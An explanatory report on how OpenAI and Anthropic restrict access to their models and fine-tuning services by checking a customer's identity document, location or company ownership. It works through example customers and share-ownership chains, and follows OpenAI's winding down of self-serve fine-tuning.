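# Identity and nationality checks on access to frontier model fine-tuning

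## What is fine-tuning, and what can an identity gate check?

Identity and nationality checks restrict who may use or customize a developer's AI models, based on the customer's identity, location or company ownership. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced organization verification, which asks for a government ID from a country on the company's approved list. Customers had to pass it before they could use reinforcement fine-tuning, one kind of customization. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred companies with majority owners in China and other countries where it does not offer its services, wherever those companies operate.

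A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Like other language models, it consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training and determine what text the model produces in response to its input. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the servers run the model and return the answer. Each request comes from an account that the developer can approve, monitor or close. An identity gate depends on this control, because a company that has downloaded a model's weights can run and retrain the model on its own machines.

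### Prompting and fine-tuning

Customers ordinarily adapt a model to a job by putting instructions, background documents and a few sample answers in the prompt, and the model will usually follow them. This does not change the model's weights, so the customer's next request uses the same weights, as does every other customer's.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a customer's data, which changes the model's weights. The customer's version stays on the developer's servers, and the customer calls it through the same API under a separate name. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, describes mostly practical advantages over prompting. A customer can supply more examples than fit in one request, send shorter and cheaper prompts afterwards, and train a small model to match a large one on a single task. The guide recommends GPT-5.6 for new work with prompts,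 but the models it lists for fine-tuning are older: GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. At OpenAI, "frontier model fine-tuning" has therefore meant customizing models somewhat behind the company's best.

Suppose an accounting firm wants a model to sort its clients' questions into six categories: income tax, capital gains tax, sales tax, payroll tax, inheritance tax, and anything that needs a specialist. The firm can use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of correct answers. Its staff write out questions and label each with the right category. For example, they label "I sold the flat I used to rent out. What do I owe?" as "capital gains tax". OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty good ones, which the staff could write in an afternoon. The firm holds back some examples for testing, uploads the rest as a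 text file with one example per line, and picks a base model.

OpenAI then runs the training. For each example, the algorithm computes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. One pass through the file is an epoch. The platform saves a copy of the model after each epoch, because too many passes can make the model memorize the fifty questions without learning how to sort a new one. The firm tests the saved copies on the examples it held back and keeps the one that does best.

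The example answers can also come from another model. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and OpenAI recommends it in its guide for moving a skill from one of its large models to a smaller, cheaper one. Developers object when a competitor distills their models. The competitor needs only ordinary API access to collect the answers, and can then train its own model on them.

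Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) replaces imitation with trial and error. The model produces answers, a grader that the customer defines scores them, and training favours the high-scoring ones. The accounting firm still records the right category for each question, but now the grader uses it to mark the model's attempts. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, half of the score depends on whether a short answer exactly matches the reference and half on how well another model rates the accompanying explanation. The firm could copy that scheme:

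score = 0.5 × (category correct: 0 or 1) + 0.5 × (quality of explanation: 0 to 1)

The training loop has three steps, which OpenAI lists as sample, grade, update. The model might write four answers to the question about the flat. Two name capital gains tax, one with a sound explanation (rated 1, total score 1.0) and one with a muddled explanation (rated 0.2, total 0.6). The other two name income tax and score 0.1 and 0. The algorithm then makes a small change to the weights, called a policy-gradient update, that makes high-scoring answers more likely. In common versions of the method, it first subtracts the average score, here 0.425, from each answer's score. As a result, both capital gains answers become more likely, with the largest increase for the well-explained one, and both income tax answers become less likely. The loop then moves on to the next question, and eventually goes through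 the whole dataset again.

This only works if the model sometimes gets the answer right already. If all four attempts score zero, the algorithm has no better answer to reinforce. Training can also reward lucky guesses, since a model choosing blindly among six categories would be right about one time in six. To reduce this problem, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, which includes tax analysis among its examples, suggests adding more categories or asking for a short written answer. Grading the model's explanation also helps. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*, the post that opened RFT to verified organizations (API customers that have passed the company's organization verification), reports that Accordance, an early tester, saw a 40% improvement on tax and accounting work. The post does not explain what Accordance measured, so it shows what kind of customer wanted RFT more clearly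 than how well RFT works.

OpenAI is now closing the service. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

Developers treat fine-tuning as riskier than prompting because the customer changes the model itself, which can weaken its training to refuse dangerous requests. The changed behaviour persists in every later request, with no suspicious prompt for the developer to notice. OpenAI therefore screens training files automatically before training starts, tests the finished model for 13 categories of harmful output, and blocks its deployment if too many answers in any category fail.

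### Location, document and ownership

Those safeguards apply to the data and the finished model. An identity gate instead checks who the customer is, and the customer must pass before a model or feature unlocks. Such a gate can take account of countries in three ways, and developers have used all three.

A location test checks where the customer is or lives. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it may block or suspend accounts that connect from an unsupported country, meaning one not on its list of places where people may use its services. The rule covers ChatGPT and the API, and therefore fine-tuning, which runs through the API. It applies to travellers as well as residents, so someone who opened an account at home may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country. OpenAI also blocks customers who use a payment method from outside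 the supported countries.

A document test checks which country issued the customer's identity document. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original, physical ID from a supported country, and customers had to pass this test to use RFT. The issuing country is often but not always the holder's country of citizenship. OpenAI accepts driver's licences, residence permits and employment authorization cards as well as passports, and governments issue residence permits to foreigners. Some OpenAI products require a separate business verification, which checks company records, not passports.

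An ownership test checks which country's companies own or control the customer. A company fails the test in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) if businesses headquartered in unsupported regions own more than half of it, directly or through intermediaries, wherever it operates. Anthropic argues that the law in countries like China can compel a parent company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad are still subject to that pressure. It also cites distillation as a concern. The test applies to Anthropic's services generally, not specifically to fine-tuning.

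Failing some of these tests has more serious consequences than failing others. An organization that fails OpenAI's verification keeps its existing access but doesn't get the locked feature. A customer that fails OpenAI's location test can lose its account, and one that fails Anthropic's ownership test is not allowed to use Claude at all.

### Four customers

Each test measures something different, so the same customer can pass one and fail another. For the four example customers below, we assume that New Zealand, France, Germany and Singapore are supported countries and that Russia and China are not.

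| Customer | Location test | Document test | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen resident in New Zealand | Passes | Fails with a Russian passport, passes with a New Zealand driver's licence | Passes |
| French company's office in Shanghai | Fails | Passes with a French manager's passport, fails with a Chinese colleague's ID | Passes |
| Singapore company with a majority owner in Shenzhen | Passes | Passes with a Singaporean director's ID | Fails |
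| Chinese citizen working in Germany for a German firm | Passes | Fails with a Chinese passport, passes with a German residence permit | Passes |

Whether the Russian in New Zealand passes seems to depend on which ID she presents. OpenAI also asks for an ID issued by "your country's government", which a strict reader could take to mean the country of citizenship. But OpenAI accepts residence permits, which suggests that the country of residence counts too. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether a Russian ID rules out its holder regardless of where that person lives. The company did not answer in the thread. Another user pointed out that Russia is not a supported country for the API and suggested just trying it.

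A location test turns away the French office, which has no Chinese owner, and admits the Singapore company, which has a parent in Shenzhen. An ownership test reverses both results. Developers apply different rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed supplying the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, though this concerned access to models in general, not fine-tuning specifically. Anthropic has excluded Singapore units with a majority owner in China since September 2025.

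A Chinese citizen working in Germany may never have to show an identity document. OpenAI verifies an organization through one person's ID, so if a German colleague completes the check, the rest of the staff don't have to. But if the same employee works from Beijing for a month, the location test applies to him as it does to anyone else there.

None of the three tests measures citizenship itself, but export controls can depend on it. On June 12, 2026, the United States government placed export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The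 government lifted the controls on June 30. The order concerned ordinary use rather than fine-tuning, but it shows the limits of a document test. A foreigner can pass such a test with a residence permit, which would not have allowed them to use the models under the order.

### Identifying a customer and refusing one

Verifying a customer's identity is separate from refusing a customer because of where they come from, though one passport upload can serve both purposes. Nationality-based gating is any use of the location, document or ownership test to deny access, regardless of what the customer has done. Without refusing anyone by nationality, a developer can use identity checks to keep a banned user from returning under a new email address, or to trace several suspicious accounts to one person. OpenAI, for example, allows an individual to verify only one account or organization, and this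 limit doesn't depend on nationality.

Anthropic's identity check on Claude accounts comes close to identification without exclusion. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts physical photo IDs from "most countries", may ask for a live selfie, and promises to use the data only to confirm who the person is. In practice, the check may also exclude some people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a policy, in force since November 12, 2026, that ties eligibility to the user's location and the company's ownership. Yet some users reported that their accounts were closed after they verified with a Chinese passport, while others with similar stories kept their access. The closures alone don't show whether Anthropic objected to the passport or concluded that the user was living in China.

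Exclusion without identification is easier still. A developer can refuse connections from an unsupported country without learning anybody's name.

A document test might leave a country out for an innocent reason, which is that the developer, or the contractor that checks its documents, can't tell that country's genuine IDs from forgeries. This explanation looks doubtful for Russia, at least. A user in the forum thread, who named the identity-checking company Persona as OpenAI's contractor, had found the Russian internal passport among the document types in Persona's database. That is one user's observation, and Persona may recognize a type of document without being able to authenticate it reliably. But if Persona can check a Russian passport and OpenAI still turns its holder away, the reason is the list of supported countries rather than doubt about the person's identity.

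## How did OpenAI's organization verification control fine-tuning?

OpenAI introduced organization verification in April 2025 as a condition for using some of its newest models. A month later, it required customers to pass the same check before running reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, a small reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering). Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, launched the same day, was open to every paying API customer.

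### The check in April 2025

OpenAI was already using Persona for a lighter check. In a customer story on its website, Persona describes comparing new OpenAI users with more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. The comparison takes 18 milliseconds and is invisible to over 99% of users. OpenAI thought it excessive to ask everyone for a government ID at sign-up. But Jake Brill, who led product for the company's integrity team, was interested in checking developers further, by confirming that "a developer is who they say they are" and then looking up the business in an official registry.

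The first half of that plan arrived in April 2025. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) quoted the rules from OpenAI's help page. The developer needed a valid government ID from a country where OpenAI offered its API. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, or about four a year. OpenAI did not promise that every organization would be eligible, and it advised those it turned away to check again later.

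A developer who tried the process when it first appeared described it in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Together with another user's account of Persona's usual procedure, the thread gives these steps:

1. The developer opened the organization's general settings and started the verification. OpenAI required a payment method on file, even from customers who had prepaid credit.
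2. OpenAI sent the developer to Persona's website, where Persona's own terms applied.
3. The developer photographed the ID with a camera. Uploading an existing file was not an option.
4. The developer took a selfie. Persona's software compared it with the photo on the ID, looked for signs of a live person in front of the camera, and checked the details on the ID against official databases.

In *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, a researcher who wanted to use reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) reported that OpenAI accepted the verification immediately. Other people got stuck partway through the process or were refused.

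Persona stores images of the person's ID and face on OpenAI's behalf, according to terms a user quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*. Under those terms, it destroys the face-scan measurements it takes from the photos either when verification is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, unless the law requires it to keep them longer. The user concluded that Persona keeps the ID images indefinitely, but the quoted passage doesn't state how long it keeps them. The user also found in Persona's technical documentation that a client such as OpenAI can retrieve a person's ID record through Persona's API. OpenAI could therefore have access to ID documents as well as the results of the checks, although the documentation doesn't show whether OpenAI has retrieved any.

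The steps that users described included no check of who owned the organization, or of whether the person with the ID did anything there beyond logging in to its account. A company with a Chinese parent could therefore pass, unless OpenAI found it ineligible for unpublished reasons.

OpenAI said it introduced verification because a small minority of developers were using its API in violation of its usage policies. It wrote that verification would "mitigate unsafe use of AI" while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) noted that OpenAI had recently announced that it had removed some accounts of users from China and North Korea. Singh suggested that OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent the copying of its models.

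Preventing misuse explains why OpenAI would limit how often one person can verify, but not why the country that issued the ID should matter. The help-page text that Singh quotes gives no separate reason for the country condition.

### A rule about documents, often taken for a rule about residence

The country condition is not a rule about where the developer lives, though professional analysts have read it as one. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* listed the ability to block "rogue country-based developers" among OpenAI's likely reasons for requiring verification.

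An ID is poor evidence of where somebody is based. A Canadian who moves to Beijing still meets the written ID requirement, so OpenAI can exclude her only under its separate location rule. A newcomer to Canada whose only ID is Chinese can use the ordinary API, but he can't complete the check himself until he has an accepted ID, such as a Canadian driver's licence.

The country condition excluded only a small number of places. According to Singh, OpenAI accepted IDs from over 200 countries, which must include territories, since the United Nations has only 193 member states. Developers who were unsure whether their country was accepted had to start the verification process to find out.

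### What verification unlocked

OpenAI's restrictions on unverified customers varied by usage tier. It sorts API customers into these tiers mainly by how much they have spent. In 2025 there were five tiers, and spending $1,000 was enough to reach the top one. The table combines the release dates in OpenAI's *Changelog* with what customers reported at the time. The two May rows concern fine-tuning, and the rest concern ordinary use.

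| Release date | Model or feature | Customers without verification |
|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Tiers 1–3 had no access. Tiers 4–5 had access, but no reasoning summaries, and no streaming from o3 |
| April 23, 2025 | gpt-image-1, an image generator | No access at any tier |
| May 7, 2025 | RFT on o4-mini | No access |
| May 7, 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano | Access at all paid tiers |
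| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | Access, but no streaming |

Streaming means that the API delivers an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. A reasoning summary is a short account of the steps a reasoning model took before it answered. Verification also unlocked these summaries for two older models, o1 and o3-mini, according to a passage from OpenAI's help page that a user quoted in *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*. According to the same passage, some organizations already had access to the gated models and features without verifying, so there were exceptions to the general rule in the table.

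The rules puzzled customers. The user who started that thread could get a complete answer from o3 but received an error when requesting a streamed one. Another user objected that OpenAI had not justified treating streaming as a higher risk. Four months later, a developer who met the same restriction on GPT-5 argued in the forum thread *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 ...?* that OpenAI should give unverified organizations full access to a model or none. Streaming doesn't seem to make a dangerous answer more dangerous, since the customer gets the same text either way. The objection is weaker for reasoning summaries, which partly show how the model reached its answer and could help someone copy the model.

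For o3 and o4-mini, a long record of spending could partly replace an ID. A company that had spent $1,000 could use both models without a passport on file, but a new customer could not. Image generation had no such exception. In *Gpt-images-1 403*, a customer on the highest tier posted an error message refusing access, with instructions to verify the organization and then allow up to 15 minutes for access to start.

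### Reinforcement fine-tuning for verified organizations

OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) in December 2024 as a trial for selected partners. When the company opened it more widely on May 7, 2025, it replaced the personal invitation with a standard ID check, so most developers gained access for the first time. The launch was also the first time customers could fine-tune any of OpenAI's reasoning models.

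McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning ...* that OpenAI launched RFT on o4-mini for verified organizations and supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano for every paid tier that day. The verification requirement therefore applied to the more powerful method on the more capable model. An unverified organization could still change the weights of GPT-4.1 nano by uploading examples.

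OpenAI let unverified companies on its high-spending tiers, 4 and 5, prompt o4-mini within their usage limits, but required them to verify before running RFT on it. This fits the view that fine-tuning is riskier than prompting, but OpenAI gave no reason for the requirement in its launch post. It may simply have treated RFT as another advanced feature that should require its existing verification check.

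VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training, billed by the second, and did not charge for time in the queue or for safety checks. Customers who used an OpenAI model as the grader also paid the normal API rates for those requests. Customers who shared their training data with OpenAI got a 50% discount.

The researcher on the Alignment Forum tried the service about a month after launch. The smallest job that seemed possible had 14 training examples and 6 for validation. It took two hours, mostly for preparation, data checks and a final test against OpenAI's usage policies. The training itself should have taken around 20 minutes, which would cost about $33 at the list price. By default, a customer on the top tier could run four jobs a day.

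Customers who passed the identity check still faced limits on how they could train the model. RFT trained o4-mini on single answers only, so customers couldn't use it to teach the model to carry out a long task by acting, seeing the result and acting again. Customers could write their own grading programs in Python, but these ran on OpenAI's servers without internet access. Moderation was on by default, and the researcher thought it might interfere with some safety research. OpenAI told a developer in its launch thread that it did not yet support graders outside its systems, and the researcher found the same, so VentureBeat's report that customers could use outside models as graders appears to be mistaken.

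The results that OpenAI promoted came from companies that had used RFT before the general launch. VentureBeat described Accordance's improvement as a 39% gain in accuracy on tax analysis. Ambience Healthcare's model for assigning medical billing codes scored 12 points above a baseline set by physicians. SafetyKit, which moderates content, raised its model's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 86% to 90%. OpenAI chose these success stories, so they don't show how a typical customer fared. They do suggest that organizations that could not or would not verify missed out on better performance on narrow tasks with answers that a grader can check.

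### How the rules had changed by October 2026

By October 2026 OpenAI had added the second half of Brill's plan. Its help page describes two checks, one on the business and one on a person, and a product may require either or both. OpenAI asks the business for its legal name as it appears in official records, its address and contact details, and an accurate description of what it does or how it plans to use OpenAI's services. It may also ask for a tax or registration number, company documents, and proof that the applicant is authorized to apply. Reviewers may compare this information with registration and tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening". They can then approve the application, decline it or ask for more information.

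Where OpenAI asks for both a business check and an individual ID check, one employee with a suitable passport is no longer enough, which closes part of the gap in the 2025 process. Company records can also reveal a foreign parent. But OpenAI does not list ownership among the information it asks for, and it does not publish a rule that a company with a Chinese parent fails. One of its common reasons for refusal is that an organization "does not meet current eligibility requirements", which could include an ownership test but does not confirm that one exists.

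OpenAI still verifies a person by checking an ID, which must come from a supported country. In 2025 an ID holder could verify another organization after 90 days, but now each person can verify only one account or organization, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. This makes it harder for one person to vouch for multiple organizations, but it also affects honest consultants who manage accounts for several clients.

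A refusal is hard to contest. OpenAI doesn't manually override results or provide further details about individual decisions. An applicant can retry or appeal only if the verification process allows it. Someone with an unsupported ID may therefore never learn whether the country, the photograph or something else caused the refusal.

### The end of the gated service

These stricter rules came too late to affect most fine-tuning, because OpenAI had begun closing the service in the spring of 2026, starting with the model that RFT depended on. The dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of products it is withdrawing, and from its November version.

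| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 22, 2026 | OpenAI announces that o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions will shut down in October |
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown date for o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and their fine-tuned versions |
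| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start new jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | Shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions |

The October shutdown seems to have gone ahead on time. By mid-November OpenAI had removed o4-mini and the other models due to close on October 23 from its list of models awaiting shutdown. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026) pointed out that o4-mini was the only model available for RFT. So the service ended in October for RFT customers, although the general deadline for new fine-tuning jobs is in January. Anyone who had trained a version of o4-mini for tax questions lost that version with the base model. Microsoft (2026) had set a longer schedule for the OpenAI models it offers through its own cloud.

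New customers could verify their organization and start using reinforcement fine-tuning from May 7, 2025 until May 7, 2026. After that, verification no longer gave new customers access. For customers who were already training models, the gated service lasted about seventeen and a half months.

If the last supervised fine-tuning customers finish a model on January 6, 2027, they will have eight days to use it before OpenAI shuts down its base model. OpenAI announced the shutdown on October 14, three months ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model running longer by arranging dedicated capacity.

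*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the closure to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and producing the required format, and that prompting them is now cheaper and faster, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. It had given a different reason for retiring o4-mini. In an April email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. OpenAI mentioned neither misuse nor the identity check in either explanation, so the closure is not evidence that verification had failed or succeeded.

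OpenAI's account of falling demand is plausible, and people outside the company gave similar ones. Sawers quoted Rinat Abdullin, the founder of an AI consultancy, who thought fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a strong model the right context and tools. But OpenAI partly influenced that demand by offering only its older models for fine-tuning. Fewer people will choose those as the newest models get further ahead of them.

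Cost may also have played a part. Customers on OpenAI's forum, who had no inside information, guessed that the company was short of computing power or, as one suggested in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wanted to save money. The fine-tuning service had once been popular. According to OpenAI, thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024, before RFT existed.

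### What verification still unlocks

OpenAI has kept verification even though it no longer offers the fine-tuning that verification controlled. Its help page no longer names the models and features that require the check, and refers instead to "certain products, features, models, or programs". Advertising with OpenAI requires the business check but no ID. In the winter of 2025–26, users in *Image generation API not enabled on billing-enabled account* still reported that image generation required ID verification.

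OpenAI has shut down most of the models it gated in 2025. The October shutdowns included gpt-image-1, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. OpenAI is due to shut down o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on December 11, 2026, so companies that verified in 2025 to get streaming from o3 will soon lose access to that model.

OpenAI now requires separate approval for some of its most sensitive models. This approval covers ordinary use rather than fine-tuning, and it depends on the customer's intended use as well as its identity. Daybreak, the cybersecurity programme, has two levels. The first gives approved defenders access to general models for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. The second requires its own approval and adds models trained for security work, which customers may use to reproduce attacks only in tests they are explicitly authorized to run. A similar programme for the life sciences offers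 GPT-6 Rosalind, a biological research model released on October 30, 2026. Only approved organizations can use it, and only for internal research by authorized staff.

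## How does Anthropic's ownership rule decide which companies are barred?

OpenAI's 2025 verification checked one person's ID, so a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent could pass by having a Singaporean director present theirs. Anthropic changed its terms on September 4, 2025 to exclude such firms regardless of who presents ID. Its rule covers all use of Claude, very little of which has been fine-tuning.

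### The gap for foreign subsidiaries

Anthropic's older terms restricted where customers could use Claude. For customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) allowed use only "in the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports", a clause that didn't mention who owned the customer. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already ineligible. However, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and use Claude from there without breaking the location rule. Anthropic wrote that companies from restricted regions were getting access in this way.

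Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called the 2025 change the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cited a Financial Times report that the change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

### Anthropic's reasons

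Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that a country like China can legally compel a parent company based there to share data. The parent can pass the order on to a subsidiary abroad, because it can replace the subsidiary's directors if they refuse. A shareholder with 10% usually can't do that, which explains why Anthropic set the threshold at majority ownership.

Anthropic said a subsidiary might use Claude to build applications that end up serving a hostile state's military or intelligence services, or might use distillation to improve its parent's AI and compete with American and allied companies. The announcement gives no example of a subsidiary that had done either.

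Distillation is a weaker reason for an ownership rule than compulsion is. Anthropic's 2024 cloud terms already prohibited every customer, including American ones, from training competing models without its approval, and its *Commercial Terms of Service* contain the same ban. The ownership rule lets Anthropic refuse a customer without first catching it training a competing model. But a company that hides its identity can evade the ownership rule as easily as the ban. 袁 (2026) recounts in *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude account closures, that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. All three are Chinese companies, which the location rule excluded long before 2025.

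### Control and the 50% line

The 2025 announcement bars organizations if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from places where Anthropic doesn't permit its products. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

Because of the word "includes", the 50% line is an example of control, not its definition. A company with a 45% Chinese owner could still be barred if Anthropic decides that the owner controls it in some other way. Under the commercial terms, which incorporate Anthropic's policy on supported regions, the word "including" is "not limiting" and neither side counts as the drafter. Customers therefore can't rely on the common legal principle that a court reads an unclear clause against whoever wrote it.

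The rule also depends on where a company's owner is headquartered. Tencent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch company, so a test based on incorporation or shareholders' nationality might not identify it as Chinese. But Tencent's head office is in Shenzhen, so a Singapore company that it majority-owns fails Anthropic's test. Conversely, a start-up that moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore might no longer count as Chinese, depending on what Anthropic accepts as a headquarters, which the announcement doesn't define.

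### Counting shares through a chain

The word "indirectly" is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 70% of a software firm in Berlin, and each owner's share of the votes equals its ownership stake.

One method multiplies the shares along the chain:

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

The Shenzhen company has a 42% economic interest in the Berlin firm, meaning it would ultimately receive 42 cents of each euro paid out to shareholders. This is less than half, so the Berlin firm passes.

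The other method traces control. The Shenzhen company has 60% of the votes in the Singapore company, so it can choose the directors, who decide how to vote the Singapore company's entire 70% stake in the Berlin firm. The Shenzhen company therefore controls 70% of the votes in the Berlin firm, and the Berlin firm fails the ownership rule.

In a single chain, following control always catches at least as many companies as multiplying does, because the product can exceed one half only if every share in the chain does. With several chains, the results can reverse. Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 45% of a Munich firm directly. It also owns 40% of another Singapore company, which holds a further 20% of the Munich firm. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives:

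0.45 + (0.40 × 0.20) = 0.53

The Munich firm fails if we multiply the stakes along the ownership chain. If we instead count indirect stakes only when they are held through a controlled company, it passes, because 40% isn't enough to control the second Singapore company and only the direct 45% counts.

The table adds two simpler cases: a firm with two separate Chinese shareholders and a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a German company.

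| Customer | Multiplying shares | Following control | Under the 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin firm, owned through a chain | 42%, passes | 70%, fails | Probably fails |
| Munich firm, owned through two paths | 53%, fails | 45%, passes | Unclear |
| Firm with Chinese companies holding 30% and 25% | 55%, fails | Passes unless the two act together | Probably fails |
| 50/50 joint venture | 50%, passes | Depends on who has the deciding vote | Passes the 50% line, but control is unclear |

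Under the published wording, indirect stakes count and a stake of exactly 50% doesn't bar a company, but there is no method for calculating an indirect stake. The best guides for the Berlin firm are the general sentence about control and Anthropic's argument about compulsion. The second applies because the Shenzhen company could pass an order down the chain of ownership even though it would receive less than half of the profits. The Munich firm is harder to classify because the Shenzhen company holds a majority of its economic value but not of its votes.

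The 50% sentence refers to "companies" in the plural, so the natural reading adds the two Chinese shareholders' stakes together. Anthropic's reasoning supports this reading, because the Chinese government could put pressure on both. If one shareholder were Chinese and the other Russian, neither government could direct a majority on its own, but the stakes would still total 55%, and the wording makes no exception for that case.

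The 50% rule does not bar the joint venture, because the Chinese partner owns exactly half of it and the rule covers only companies that are more than half owned. US sanctions are stricter, since they also cover companies in which blocked parties own exactly half. The joint venture might still fail Anthropic's general test if the Chinese partner had a casting vote or could appoint the chief executive. It is less clear that a veto would be enough, because it would let the partner block decisions but not order the company to hand over data.

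### The wording in force since November 2026

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced new versions of its usage policy and its supported regions policy, which took effect on November 12. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the usage policy's changes as clarifications, and Anthropic used the same description for its regional restrictions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), a company is now ineligible in any of these situations:

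- It is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region.
- People or organizations in an unsupported region own a majority stake in it.
- People or organizations in an unsupported region control it.

The new wording clarifies cases that the 2025 announcement left open, even if Anthropic always meant the rule this way. The announcement's 50% sentence counted only companies as owners, so it didn't clearly bar a Berlin firm whose sole owner was an investor living in Shanghai, although the general sentence might have. The new wording does bar that firm. It also covers place of incorporation, so a French group's subsidiary registered in Shanghai is ineligible even while its staff work from Paris.

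Control is now a separate ground for exclusion, so the Berlin firm in our chain would find it very hard to argue that it passes at 42%. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, also describes the ban as covering direct and indirect majority control. A joint venture whose Chinese partner has the casting vote would probably fail too. The Munich firm's position depends on whether a "majority stake" includes the 8% that the Shenzhen company holds through a business it doesn't control.

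EconoTimes and Kommersant differ on whether an owner's nationality matters. EconoTimes refers to people in unsupported regions, so a Berlin firm owned by a Russian who lives there would not be barred. Kommersant refers to control by people "from" those regions, which might include that owner. It is clearer about employees, stating that a company controlled by Russians is ineligible regardless of its employees' citizenship or location. Kommersant also reports that the ban covers Claude bought through cloud platforms and resellers.

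### What the identity checks show about ownership

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, seven months after it introduced the ownership rule. It uses Persona, the same contractor OpenAI uses. In the first version of the check, a user photographed a physical ID and might also have to take a selfie. Anthropic said the check would typically take less than five minutes. Persona holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example when it reviews an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them to its own systems.

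Most customers apparently never see this check. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said it applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A check can follow access from an unsupported region or unauthorized resale of Claude, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI, by contrast, required everyone who wanted reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) to verify first. By November 12, Anthropic had not published how many people it had checked. Some users said they lost their accounts after showing Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026).

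A German manager at the Berlin firm in our example could pass the identity check with a German passport without Anthropic learning about the firm's ownership link to Shenzhen. A later version of Anthropic's help page adds a business check, in which an organization gives its legal name, address and registration number and one person shows an ID. Anthropic doesn't list shareholders among the information it requires, and it promises to ask only for the minimum needed to verify identity.

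The registration number is the most useful of these details, because Anthropic could use it to look up the owners. Germany's company register includes shareholder lists for ordinary private companies, and Singapore's register sells company profiles that name shareholders. Two searches would lead from the Berlin firm to its Singapore parent and on to Shenzhen. If the holding company were in the British Virgin Islands, the second search would fail, because the registry there doesn't open shareholder lists to the general public. A register might also name a nominee, who holds shares on someone else's behalf. The help page doesn't mention whether Anthropic makes such searches.

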